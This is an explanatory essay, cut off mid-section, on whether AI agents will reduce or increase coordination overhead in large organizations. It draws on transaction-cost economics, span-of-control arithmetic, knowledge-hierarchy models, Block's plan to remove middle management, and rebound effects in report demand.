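# Will AI agents shrink or expand coordination work inside large organizations?

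## What coordination overhead is and how it is measured

Coordination overhead is the labor and money an organization spends on directing, informing, aligning and checking work, rather than doing it. In a bank or a hospital group, it includes budget meetings, status reports, sign-offs, performance reviews, handovers between departments, and the work of compliance and audit staff. Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* describes coordination as managing dependencies among activities. If a billing team cannot start until a sales team has closed the order, someone has to make sure that the order closes and that billing hears about it. That person may not have a manager's title, which makes coordination overhead hard to measure.

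AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction between steps, can now do part of this labor. Some people expect the overhead to shrink, because agents report, route and schedule for very little money. Others expect it to multiply, because agents produce more work for people to direct and check. A third view is that it will move, as companies start buying from outside what they used to manage inside, or start managing inside what they used to buy. Knowing why the overhead exists helps in choosing among these predictions, and the standard explanation is nearly ninety years old.

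### Why firms have managers at all

Economists of the 1930s had a good explanation of how prices direct people and materials to where they are worth most. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that this explanation does not apply inside firms, where a workman moves from department Y to department X because he is told to, not because X pays better. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production.

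Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. The buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, under which the worker accepts a certain pay and agrees to obey directions within limits. Leaving the details open is useful because a company that hires an accountant in January does not know what it will want from her in September, and deciding later costs less than negotiating a new contract each time. Coase thought this mattered much more for labor than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main terms in advance.

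Economists now call the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, writing a contract, monitoring it and enforcing it *transaction costs*. These costs explain why firms exist, but not why one enormous firm doesn't do everything. Coase's answer was that organizing work inside a firm also has a cost. This cost, which a firm takes on to avoid transaction costs, is its coordination overhead. It tends to rise as the firm grows, because managers handle more transactions, of more kinds and in more places, and make more mistakes about where to put staff and equipment. So a firm expands until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or having another firm organize it.

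New technology can shift this margin in either direction. Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger because they cut the cost of organizing people at a distance. In a footnote, he added that most inventions change both the cost of organizing and the cost of using the market, so firms will get smaller if the telephone lowers the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing. The footnote's point fits AI agents rather well, since an agent that can schedule a company's staff can also solicit bids from outside suppliers.

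Coase left the margin between firm and market hard to locate. People could explain any arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost, which gave the idea a bad name. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) recounts how he tried to make it predictive by asking how specialized the investments behind a transaction are. A simple market contract works well when both sides use generic assets, because either can find someone else. But if one side has invested in something that loses value in any other use, competition among many bidders gives way to negotiation between two parties who are stuck with each other. When something unforeseen happens, they may fight over who bears the cost. Putting both under one owner then has the advantage, because a common boss can settle the dispute.

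In *Microanalytic Business History*, Williamson considers why one company would own both a blast furnace and a rolling mill. Williamson thinks it matters how easily separate owners could reach agreement and, above all, adapt to disturbances nobody foresaw. The usual explanation was that keeping the two stages together saves heat, but separate companies could own neighboring plants and trade by contract.

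Skills can be specialized in the same way. What an employee learns on the job about how one company works is worth less anywhere else. Much of a middle manager's knowledge is of this kind, such as whom to ask, which approvals matter, and why the last reorganization failed. This is a reason to expect firms to keep a good part of their coordination inside even when outside suppliers get cheap. Williamson reports that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, with broadly supportive results.

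He also explains more precisely than Coase why one big firm doesn't do everything. A merger weakens the incentives that the market provided, and the firm relies on administration in their place. If a company could buy its supplier, leave it to run as before, and step in only when that created a gain, the merged company would never do worse than the two separate ones, and firms could keep merging without loss. But nobody can enforce the promise to leave the supplier alone. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profit through depreciation and internal prices. The supplier's staff no longer own the machines and may take worse care of them, with damage that shows only later. Office politics also grows with the size of the firm.

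### What layers cost

Past a certain size, one boss cannot supervise everyone, so firms put managers between the top and the front line. In a 1967 article, *Hierarchical control and optimum firm size*, Williamson argued that these layers limit the size of firms, because information travels up through them and instructions travel down, and each layer distorts some of what it passes on. He borrowed his illustration from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and found that the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

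van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, work through the arithmetic. If 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the next boss intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% arrive undamaged. More generally, let *a* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In a firm with *n* levels, counting the top and the front line, the fraction that survives the whole trip is *a* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times, or *a*ⁿ⁻¹. Nobody has to be lazy or disloyal for this to happen, though it gets worse if they are.

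Marris and Mueller disputed this result in 1980 with a model in which effective monitoring corrects the errors and organizations can grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their objection seems too quick, because a manager who receives a garbled report can count the boxes in the warehouse or compare the report with the ledger, and so recover the information lost as it was passed along. Audit departments do this as their job. It seems better to treat Williamson's compounding as the loss a firm would suffer if it did nothing, and to count the money it spends on preventing that loss as part of the overhead.

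### Span, layers and managerial intensity

Researchers describe the shape of a hierarchy with a few numbers. The *span of control* is how many people, or agents, report directly to one manager. A *management layer* is one level of rank between the front line and the chief executive. *Managerial intensity* is managers as a share of all employees. *Flattening* a company means removing layers, usually by widening spans.

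Simple arithmetic connects them. Take a firm with *N* front-line workers in which every manager has a span of *s*. It needs *N*/*s* first-line managers. Those managers need managers of their own, *N*/*s*² of them, and so on up to the chief. The series adds up to roughly *N*/(*s* − 1). With 10,000 front-line workers, a span of 6 calls for about 10,000/5 = 2,000 managers, and a span of 12 for about 10,000/11, or a little over 900. Counted level by level, with fractions rounded up and the chief at the narrower span taking eight direct reports instead of six, the two firms look like this:

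| | Span of 6 | Span of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First-line managers | 1,667 | 834 |
| Second level | 278 | 70 |
| Third level | 47 | 6 |
| Fourth level | 8 | none |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| All managers | 2,001 | 911 |
| Management layers below the chief | 4 | 3 |
| Managerial intensity | 16.7% | 8.3% |

Doubling the span of control removes more than half the managers but only one layer of management. About three quarters of the managers removed are first-line supervisors, so flattening reduces headcount mostly at the bottom of the hierarchy and hardly at all among executives.

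A wider span of control can either reduce or increase Williamson's control loss, the share of an instruction lost between the chief and the workers. An instruction passes through five steps when each manager has 6 subordinates, and four when each has 12. If 95% survives each step, 81% reaches the worker in the flatter firm and 77% in the taller one. But a manager with 12 subordinates has half as much time for each. If that lowers the share surviving each step to below about 93.8%, a drop of little more than one percentage point, the flatter firm ends up with less control than the taller one. The effect of flattening therefore depends heavily on whether AI can help managers supervise more people without supervising each one less well.

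Managerial intensity, span of control and number of layers do not always move together. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, a study of how collaboration software affected management, Gulati, Puranam and colleagues compare two imaginary firms. Each has ten employees, five of them managers, so managerial intensity is 50% in both, but their spans and layers differ. For example, the first firm could have one chief over four managers who share five workers, which makes three levels. The second could have its five managers in a single chain, with all five workers under the lowest, which makes six. Averaging the span level by level, as researchers typically do, gives about 2.6 for the first firm and 1.8 for the second. Someone who looked only at layers would think the two firms had very different amounts of management.

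Part of this gap comes from how the span is averaged. Everyone except the chief reports to exactly one manager, so averaging over managers instead of levels must give a span of 9/5 = 1.8 in both firms. The 10,000-worker example avoids this problem because every manager there has the same span, but spans in real companies vary more. For this reason, Gulati and colleagues prefer managerial intensity as the best single measure of how much supervision a firm has available. It still doesn't measure who makes decisions. A firm can cut managers and keep every decision at the top, provided each remaining manager supervises more people.

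These numbers are harder to collect for actual companies than to define. Economists long took little interest in what happens inside firms; in his Nobel lecture, Coase described Lionel Robbins as believing that economists should study what happens on the market. Even the U.S. Census Bureau's detailed employment and pay records do not include an employee's rank. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) instead infer rank from online resumes, using how people move between job titles within more than 3,100 U.S. public firms. If people regularly move from title A to title B but seldom the other way, B ranks above A. Titles between which people move sideways belong to the same layer. By this method, the average firm has ten layers.

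Ten levels is a lot, since a pyramid that tall with six direct reports per manager would have room for ten million front-line workers. The most likely explanation is that layers inferred from promotions count ranks as well as reporting lines. A senior engineer, for example, outranks an engineer without managing one. The method also covers only the largest connected group of jobs in each firm. The figure is therefore good for comparing firms, or the same firm over time, but a poor guide to how many bosses there are between a clerk and the chief executive.

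Ewens and Giroud offer a rough check on whether hierarchy costs money. Firms with more layers report higher selling, general and administrative expenses, which include most office overhead, and they bring in less revenue per employee. They are also more profitable. These are correlations, and successful firms may just be able to afford more managers, but the link with profit is still a reason not to treat overhead as waste. Company accounts have no separate line for coordination, so researchers rely on proxies such as these expenses, which also include the cost of the sales force.

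### What an AI agent can do in an office

As of late 2026, agents handle a fair share of the clerical work of coordination. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill out online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, do online research and draft summaries in a user's email. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scores 72.6% and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

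Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

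The closest test to this subject is ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent has to keep up with changing responsibilities and follow an organization's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The best model therefore failed about three days in ten, and a supervisor who cannot tell in advance which days will fail has to check them all.

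Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the same model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. His definition leaves out dealing with other people, which takes up much of a manager's day, and he adds that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

### Four questions inside "shrink or expand"

The claim that agents will shrink coordination can mean several things. It may mean that each act of coordination, such as an approval, status report or handover, will take less work, which the evidence above suggests is already happening for clerical acts. It may mean that the total amount of coordination work will fall, which also depends on how many acts there are. It may mean that there will be fewer managers, the figure that makes headlines. Or it may be about whether the work is done by a manager, a specialist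 in a control function (a department such as compliance, audit or security that checks others' work), a front-line employee or an agent. Within a single company, coordination can shrink by one of these measures and grow by another.

An identity keeps cost and quantity apart:

total overhead = number of acts × cost per act + fixed cost of control

The fixed cost is what a firm pays to keep control regardless of how many acts take place, such as the cost of writing the rules, running the access systems and employing an auditor. Cost per act has to include the time people spend checking the agent's work, or the agent will look cheaper than it is.

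Suppose a firm performs a million coordination acts a year at $40 each and has $20 million in fixed costs, for a total overhead of $60 million. If agents cut the cost per act to $10 and nothing else changes, overhead falls to $30 million. But people use more of something when it gets cheaper, which economists call a *rebound effect*. A report that costs $10 goes to people who would never have asked for it at $40. At four million acts, overhead is back to $60 million. If the firm also spends $10 million a year on permissions, logs and security for the agents, overhead reaches $60 million at only three million acts. We can therefore conclude little about total overhead from even solid evidence that agents make each act cheaper, unless we also count the acts and the new fixed costs.

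Counting managers can mislead as well. Gulati and colleagues note that a growing firm can add managers while their share of employees falls. Both the headcount and the ratio also miss coordination by people who aren't managers. If the firm with 10,000 front-line workers doubles its span from 6 to 12, it removes 1,090 managers. If each of them spent 30 hours a week on coordination, that is 32,700 hours a week. If every front-line worker now spends about three and a quarter extra hours a week briefing agents, checking their output and sorting out clashes with colleagues, the firm does as much coordination as before, with half the managerial intensity.

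## The case that agents will shrink coordination work

Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha give the boldest version of this case in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argue that a company can do without middle managers once an AI system moves the information those managers used to move. Neither is a neutral observer, since Dorsey is chief executive of the payments company Block and Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, sits on its board. The essay came out on March 31, 2026, weeks after Dorsey had cut Block's staff by 40% (Munis, 2026).

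### Management as information routing

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. Each commander collected information from below and passed decisions down, because one person can effectively manage only three to eight others. The Roman figures fit this limit loosely, since a centurion commanded ten tents and a legion had ten cohorts. American railroads adopted this structure from army engineers in the 1840s and 1850s, and large companies have kept it ever since.

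Narrow spans of control mean more layers, and more layers slow information down. Spotify's squads, Valve's flat structure and Zappos's abolition of management titles were all attempts to avoid this delay, and all ran into trouble. Dorsey and Botha think they failed because nobody had another way to route information among thousands of people.

AI is supposed to let information move between teams without passing through managers. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, plans, code and problems already exist as records. An AI system can read these and keep a current picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where the resources are going. Dorsey and Botha call this picture the company "world model". Today, an engineer who wants to know whether the lending team will finish on time might ask her manager, who would ask the lending team's manager. With the world model, she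 would ask the system instead.

A second model, of customers, draws on Block's payment data from both buyers and sellers. It would also take over some product planning. If a restaurant's cash were running low before a slow season, the system would put together a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule and offer it, without a product manager having planned the offer.

Three roles remain for people. Individual contributors build and run the parts of the system. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem, such as merchants leaving in one market segment, for perhaps 90 days, and can pull in people from several teams. Player-coaches do technical work and help the people around them develop. Dorsey and Botha see "no need for a permanent middle management layer". They say Block is at an early stage and expect parts of the change to break before they work.

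### Managers who read reports

Economists developed this view of management long before language models existed. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He rated an organization by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to act on the information it receives. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, illustrate the trade-off between the two with an example. A firm has to combine four reports into one decision, and a manager takes one period, say an hour, to read any message, whether a raw report or a colleague's summary.

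A manager working alone needs four hours to read four reports. With an assistant, each of them reads two reports and the manager then reads the assistant's summary, so the decision comes after three hours. But together they work five hours, and the extra hour is coordination overhead. In Radner's fastest organizations, even the chief reads raw reports, since waiting idle for summaries would waste time.

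Bolton and Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) arrives at a structure closer to an ordinary organization chart, because in its model new batches of reports keep arriving and the firm wants to get through as many as it can. Two subordinates read all the raw reports, and the boss reads only their summaries.

| Arrangement | Hours until the decision | Hours of labor | Hours before the next batch can start |
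|---|---|---|---|
| One manager alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Manager and one assistant | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Boss and two subordinates | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Having a boss with two subordinates takes the most labor per decision, but it still makes sense for a busy firm because nobody spends more than two hours on a batch.

The most persuasive argument that agents will shrink coordination work rests on Bolton and Dewatripont's model of efficient firms, in which people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded. An agent that reads a report in seconds removes the overload, and with it the model's only reason for employing the subordinates. The boss reads one summary and decides after an hour. Speed also helps keep information current. Garicano and Prat describe later work by Timothy Van Zandt in which slow processing leaves a firm acting on stale information, so firms in turbulent markets do better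 with fewer layers.

These models start from operations that people can split into parts without losing anything, such as adding up numbers or finding the largest one. Totaling regional sales can be split this way, but working out why sales fell in one region often can't, because the reason may lie in a detail that a summary left out. An agent that reads faster therefore helps only if it also keeps the right details.

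### Managers who answer questions

Managers also answer workers' questions. Luis Garicano built a theory of the firm on this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In a *knowledge hierarchy*, workers solve common problems themselves and pass rarer ones up to a manager who knows more. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains why this is efficient. Learning takes resources, but people can reuse what they learn as often as their time allows. It therefore takes fewer resources to teach the unusual cases to a few people, whom everyone else can ask, than to teach them to everybody.

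The span of control follows from the manager's time. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share *F* of problems alone. The worker takes the remaining share, 1 − *F*, to the manager, who spends a fraction *h* of the period on each question. With *n* workers, the manager gets *n*(1 − *F*) questions, which take up *hn*(1 − *F*) of the period. A fully occupied manager has *hn*(1 − *F*) = 1, so

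*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *F*))

If each question takes a manager half a period (*h* = 0.5) and workers solve 80% of problems alone (*F* = 0.8), ten workers ask two questions per period. Those fill the manager's time, so the span is 10.

AI can change either number. An agent that answers questions the worker would have taken to a manager raises *F*. If *F* goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the span doubles to 20, and the firm needs half as many first-line managers. Each further halving of the unsolved share doubles the span, so *F* = 0.95 gives a span of 40. Agents can have this effect by taking over a good part of the moderately difficult problems, even if they are no good at the hardest ones.

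An agent can also make each question quicker to deal with, for example by assembling the file and summarizing the dispute before the manager opens it. Cutting *h* from 0.5 to 0.25 also raises the span to 20. But the firm chooses how much its workers learn, and it has less reason to have them learn to handle a case when help takes less time. If *F* then falls to 0.6, the span goes back to 1/(0.25 × 0.4) = 10. Ten workers now ask four questions instead of two, and each takes half as long. The manager is as busy as before, and the workers decide less for themselves.

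The two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, and in the full theory cheaper communication still widens spans on balance. The distinction between information technology and communication technology matters because, as Bloom and co-authors reported in 2014, the first decentralized decisions in firms and the second centralized them. Block's world model would do both jobs. The engineer could get an answer directly from it, and anyone at the top could use it to quickly see everything below.

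The formula treats all questions as equally long, but agents will presumably take over the easy ones first, so *h* would rise for the rest. If *F* rises to 0.9 and each question that still reaches the manager takes a whole period, the span is 1/(1 × 0.1) = 10 again. The manager would have only hard cases left, and no more time for extra subordinates than before.

### How wide a span can get

Garicano's formula lets the span grow without limit as *F* approaches 1. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks what happens if AI can't remove part of the manager's job. Alex Farach, who works at Microsoft, starts with *c*, the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up, so that the largest possible span is 1/*c*. AI reduces *c* from its starting value *c*₀ according to

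*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*)

Here *K* is the firm's stock of AI capability, *γ* is how effectively that capability cuts coordination time, and *f* is the *coordination floor*, the part of a manager's attention per subordinate that AI cannot remove.

Take *c*₀ = 0.1, which is four hours of a 40-hour week for each subordinate and gives a span of 10. A floor of *f* = 0.02 means that 48 minutes a week per person will always remain. As AI capability grows, the span goes like this:

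| AI capability (*γK*) | Span with no floor | Span with a floor of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 |
| 9 | 100 | 36 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 48 |
| Limit | none | 50 |

The units of capability are arbitrary, so the table gives no dates. In the table, the two paths look much alike at first. A company whose spans have gone from 10 to 17 could be on either, so we will learn little from the early years of adoption about whether a floor exists.

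Farach has in mind decisions where work could go in materially different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives first. Farach's example is a newsroom, where AI can write up the everyday items but an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed article. The floor could exist because nobody has the information yet, because some people have better judgment than others, or because someone has to be accountable. Farach's model doesn't distinguish these reasons. Better AI may lower a floor that comes from judgment, but it won't do much to lower one that comes from the need to hold a person responsible.

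Only time that grows with the number of subordinates counts toward the floor. A fixed duty, such as a budget meeting every Monday, leaves the manager less time for everyone but cannot by itself limit the span of control.

Farach explicitly imposes the floors rather than measuring them. The closest evidence is a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), who tested AI models on decision points in software and research projects. The models were right 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared in the work so far, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. That looks like a floor, but it may not be permanent. Advice from earlier runs raised the success rate on 41 held-out tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. Judgment also hardly matters where trying both options is cheap. A software company can have agents build both versions and keep the better one, but a manufacturer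 can't both close a factory and keep it open to compare the results. The floor therefore probably varies widely between departments of the same company.

A floor also doesn't justify today's number of managers. By the formula in the previous section, 10,000 front-line workers need about 1,111 managers at a span of 10. With a floor of 0.02, the span could rise to 50 and the firm would need about 204 managers, a cut of more than 80%. With a floor of 0.08, the span could rise only to 12.5 and the firm would need about 870, a cut of a little over a fifth. The disagreement is therefore about the size of *f*, which nobody has measured.

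### Fewer managers, at what pay

The cost of overhead depends on what the remaining managers earn as well as how many there are. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's theory, easier communication lets an expert handle the problems of many more workers, which raises the expert's pay. Pay among less knowledgeable workers becomes more equal, because their own knowledge matters less once help is easy to get. Capable people in the middle lose out, because top experts used to need them as colleagues and can now replace them with a larger number of less skilled workers. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this "the shadow of superstars" and use it to explain why American wage inequality since the late 1980s has grown in the top half of the distribution but not in the bottom half.

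Farach gets a different result for managers. Skilled managers may get more out of AI, so their spans widen sooner, and their pay pulls ahead because pay rises with span in the model. But if all managers face the same floor, they all end up with the same span and the pay gap closes. This could take a very long time. In one of Farach's simulations, with a common floor of 0.06 and a strong advantage for skilled managers, the slowest manager comes within 1% of the final span only when AI capability reaches about 3.2 million units, while the paper's main simulations stop at 10.

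If floors differ from manager to manager, the gap is permanent. A manager with a floor of 0.02 ends up with 50 subordinates and one with a floor of 0.04 ends up with 25. With the parameters Farach uses, the first earns about 1.6 times as much as the second. Inequality can temporarily rise above its final level if the managers with the lowest floors also reach them fastest. In one simulation, the Gini coefficient for managers' pay, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, reaches 0.279 before settling at 0.228. These results come from the September 2026 version of the paper, in which Farach withdraws an earlier claim that pay gaps always grow faster when AI favors skilled managers more.

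Farach's model cannot show that management gets cheaper, because it fixes the split of each team's output. Managers get 35% in the simulations and workers get the rest, so a firm with a fifth as many managers spends the same share of output on them as before. Farach chose this rule for convenience, and real firms may well pay their managers a shrinking share. But the savings would match the cut in headcount only if managers with 50 subordinates accepted the same pay as managers with 10.

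### What else managers do

The arguments so far treat management as a way of handling information. People who work together have limited time and attention, and they also want different things. Garicano and Prat separate these two obstacles, and the models of Radner and of Bolton and Dewatripont deal only with the first. In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, a 1992 working-paper version of their article, Bolton and Dewatripont say their approach reduces the firm's internal organization to a communication network. Everyone in the network has the same goals. Other economists, following Calvo and Wellisz (1978), have modeled managers mainly as monitors who make sure that subordinates work.

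Block's plan is vulnerable here because its company world model rests on less reliable evidence than its customer model. Dorsey and Botha trust the customer model because it is based on payments. They call money "the most honest signal in the world", since people lie on surveys but a purchase is a fact. Much of the company model, however, is based on what employees write about their own projects, and an employee whose bonus depends on a project has a reason to describe it favorably. The system can check claims against code and test results, which helps a good deal in software but less with a negotiation or a sales relationship, where a manager who knows the people involved may notice what the written update leaves out.

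Managers also judge, and an extra judge is useful even if no information gets lost. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Sah and Stiglitz (1986) in which fallible reviewers decide whether projects go ahead. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If a project needs two approvals in a row, 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones get through. Removing the second reviewer raises the share of good projects approved by 16 percentage points but more than triples the share of bad ones. A software start-up may gladly accept that trade because a failed feature does little harm, but a bank's lending department should hesitate.

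An AI reviewer could replace the second reviewer, as long as it makes different mistakes from the first reviewer. If the first reviewer used the same model to write the assessment, the AI may approve the same errors.

Block's leaders accept that training limits spans. Their player-coaches still develop people, which takes time for each person. They also spend part of the week on technical work, which by Farach's reasoning reduces the number of people they can look after. With a floor of 0.02 of a full-time manager's week per person, a coach who spends half the week on technical work can have at most 25 people, where a full-time manager could have 50. The firm uses the same amount of coordination labor either way, but spreads it over twice as many coaches, none of whom counts as a traditional manager. A longer-run worry is that a knowledge hierarchy needs some people to become experts, and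 workers who hand every middling problem to an agent get less practice.

Disputes may be the hardest part of the job to fit into these models. Farach assumes that each additional subordinate takes up the same share of the manager's time. Disputes between subordinates grow faster than that, because ten people make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Suppose disputes take up 1.2 minutes of a manager's week for each pair. Even with no floor, a manager who did nothing else would run out of time at about 63 people. With a floor of 0.02, disputes would lower the limit from 50 people to about 35. The 1.2 minutes is made up, but any demand on the manager's time that grows with the number of pairs will eventually stop the span from widening.

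Block's design seems likely to produce disputes of this kind. Each directly responsible individual has full authority to pull people from other teams. If two of them want the same lending engineers in the same month, someone has to turn one of them down. Dorsey and Botha leave priorities to these individuals and alignment to the world model, but they don't explain who settles a dispute between two people with equal authority. The system can lay out the consequences of each choice, and it might make the decision. It's unclear whether the loser would accept that decision as readily as one from a boss. The trouble at Zappos and Valve fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a shortage of information routing.

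Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, argue cautiously, and on different grounds, that AI can flatten hierarchies. They compare the cost of a person and an AI agent at each level of a firm, adding a penalty for the risk of errors, rule breaches and reputational damage. They find that AI makes the lowest-cost hierarchy no taller, provided that removing a layer from any hierarchy taller than the best all-human one would not raise costs. If the firm does get shorter and keeps the same capacity, the average span of control widens. The condition comes close to assuming the result. They also leave out most of what a skeptic would raise, including how managers acquire and pass on knowledge, how unusual problems move up the hierarchy, and how firms divide authority between people and AI.

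Dorsey and Botha still want people to make ethical decisions, handle novel situations and make the calls where a mistake could be fatal to the company. These are close to the decisions Farach puts in the floor, so even the boldest version of the shrinking case implies a positive *f* and a limit on how far management can shrink. That case gives good reason to expect that managers who spend most of the week collecting, summarizing and passing on information will lose most of that work. It implies much smaller losses for managers who spend the week on people and hard cases.

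It also assumes that the amount of work to manage stays fixed. Garicano's formula gives each worker one problem per period. If a worker with agents gets through twice as much work and meets twice as many problems, the manager's span halves, and the firm that raised *F* from 0.8 to 0.9 is back to a span of 10. Spans may also narrow before they widen, as they do in a model of AI by Xu and colleagues (2026).

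## The case that agents will multiply coordination work

People who expect agents to increase coordination work argue that if each worker finishes twice as much, someone has to commission, read and approve twice as much, and that the agents themselves need managing. The best support for this argument is some arithmetic and one economic model. The rest is mostly commentary from people with a stake in AI, plus a few complaints from managers.

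### Cheap reports and how many people order

A company's monthly reports have a total cost of

total cost = *c* × *q*(*c*)

where *c* is the cost of one report and *q*(*c*) is the number the company orders at that cost. Economists measure how strongly *q* responds to *c* by the *elasticity* of demand. With a constant elasticity *e*, *q* is proportional to *c*⁻ᵉ, so the total is proportional to *c*¹⁻ᵉ, and halving *c* multiplies it by 2ᵉ⁻¹. At an elasticity of 0.5, the company orders 41% more reports and the total falls to 0.71 of its old level. At 1.5, it orders 2.83 times as many and the total rises to 1.41.

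| Elasticity | Reports ordered after *c* halves | Total cost of producing them | Time spent approving them, if each takes as long as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

An agent can halve the time it takes to write a report without helping the finance director decide any faster. If agents speed up only some steps of a task and people do even slightly more of it as a result, the total time spent on the other steps rises. Lewis Liu, in *Could AI wipe out middle management?*, argues that AI makes a difference only when it tackles the weakest link in a problem, which in companies could well mean the erosion of middle management. But companies that start with the writing, because it is the easy part, give managers more reports to approve.

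The person who orders a report also rarely pays for the time of the people who read it. Suppose a report costs $30 to write and $10 of other people's time to approve, and an agent cuts the writing cost to $7.50. If departments respond only to the cost of writing, with an elasticity of 1, they order four times as many reports. Spending on writing stays the same and spending on approval quadruples, so the company spends $70 for every $40 it spent before. Total spending rises unless the elasticity is about 0.6 or lower.

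Companies don't pay for their own internal reports, so there are no prices for estimating this elasticity. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI and chairs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, evidently thinks demand for projects is very elastic. In an August essay for the *People's Daily*, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026) ("How to win in the AI era"), Lee writes that people carry out perhaps fewer than 1% of their ideas, for lack of time. He expects human work and income to multiply even if AI does 80% of all work. Total work would then have to grow fivefold for human work to hold steady and tenfold for it to double. The human part of each project would be a little coordination work, directing AI through simulations and small trials.

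The evidence from inside companies is thin. For *AI来了，大厂中层不好混了* (2026) ("AI is here, and big-tech middle managers are having a hard time"), an article carried by the business site Huxiu, the WeChat publication Dingjiao One interviewed five current and former middle managers from large Chinese technology firms. Their teams' output of first drafts had more than doubled. Most of the checking fell to the managers, whose hands-on workload had risen by at least half. One said that a manager who once had to bring in 1 million yuan of results to earn 100,000 now has to bring in 1.5 million. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they do show a company creating more work by raising targets when the work became easier.

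Some of the extra output has little to do with cost, because a manager whose boss counts agents will run more of them. In November, Kai-Fu Lee called it an absurd joke to judge a company's AI program by its number of agents, the news site ifeng reported in *李开复：AI转型只看“智能体数量”是荒谬笑话* (2026). He said that reports get thicker and agents go live while nobody can say how much revenue they added or cost they saved. Yet Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, has proposed "daily active agents" as a yardstick for AI platforms.

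However, a chief executive can cap the number of reports or charge departments for their readers' time. Under a cap, *q* no longer depends on *c*, and cheaper reports save money. Lee advises judging AI by revenue, profit and cash flow.

Refusing proposals well takes time, though. Say a committee gets 100 project proposals a month, spends half an hour on each, and accepts ten. At 400 proposals it needs 200 hours instead of 50, perhaps to accept the same ten. A quota on submissions avoids the extra reading but turns away good ideas unseen. An agent could screen the proposals first, but its usefulness would depend on how many good ideas it rejected.

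### The agents' boss

Suppose a company has an agent that buys office furniture. People have to decide whether it should prioritize price or delivery time, give it a spending limit and access to the supplier list, withdraw both when the job ends, and review its orders. If it orders far too many chairs, someone has to explain the mistake to the finance department.

Colin Fisher and Sarah Touzani (2025), a management professor and the head of an AI company, expect managers to do all this for teams of AI models and to be accountable for the result. Staff who never wanted to manage anyone may end up doing it too. In *When You Work with AI, You're a Middle Manager*, Brent Ozar (2026), a technology consultant who once ran a hotel, tells technical workers who dislike working with AI that their job is now to use plain English to get others to do the work acceptably. He thinks they miss building and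 fixing things themselves. Keith Ferrazzi and Wendy Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, complain that most companies teach people to get more out of AI but not to lead it.

Garicano's formula for the span of control helps explain why agents could need more managing than people. In the earlier example, a manager could serve ten workers because they recognized the 20% of problems they couldn't solve and brought up only those. If an agent is right 80% of the time but sounds just as sure when it is wrong, the manager has to check everything. If a check takes a fifth of a period and a fix takes half a period, each agent uses 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the manager's time, so one manager can supervise about three agents. Raising the agents' accuracy to 99% increases that only to just under five, because the manager still has to check everything.

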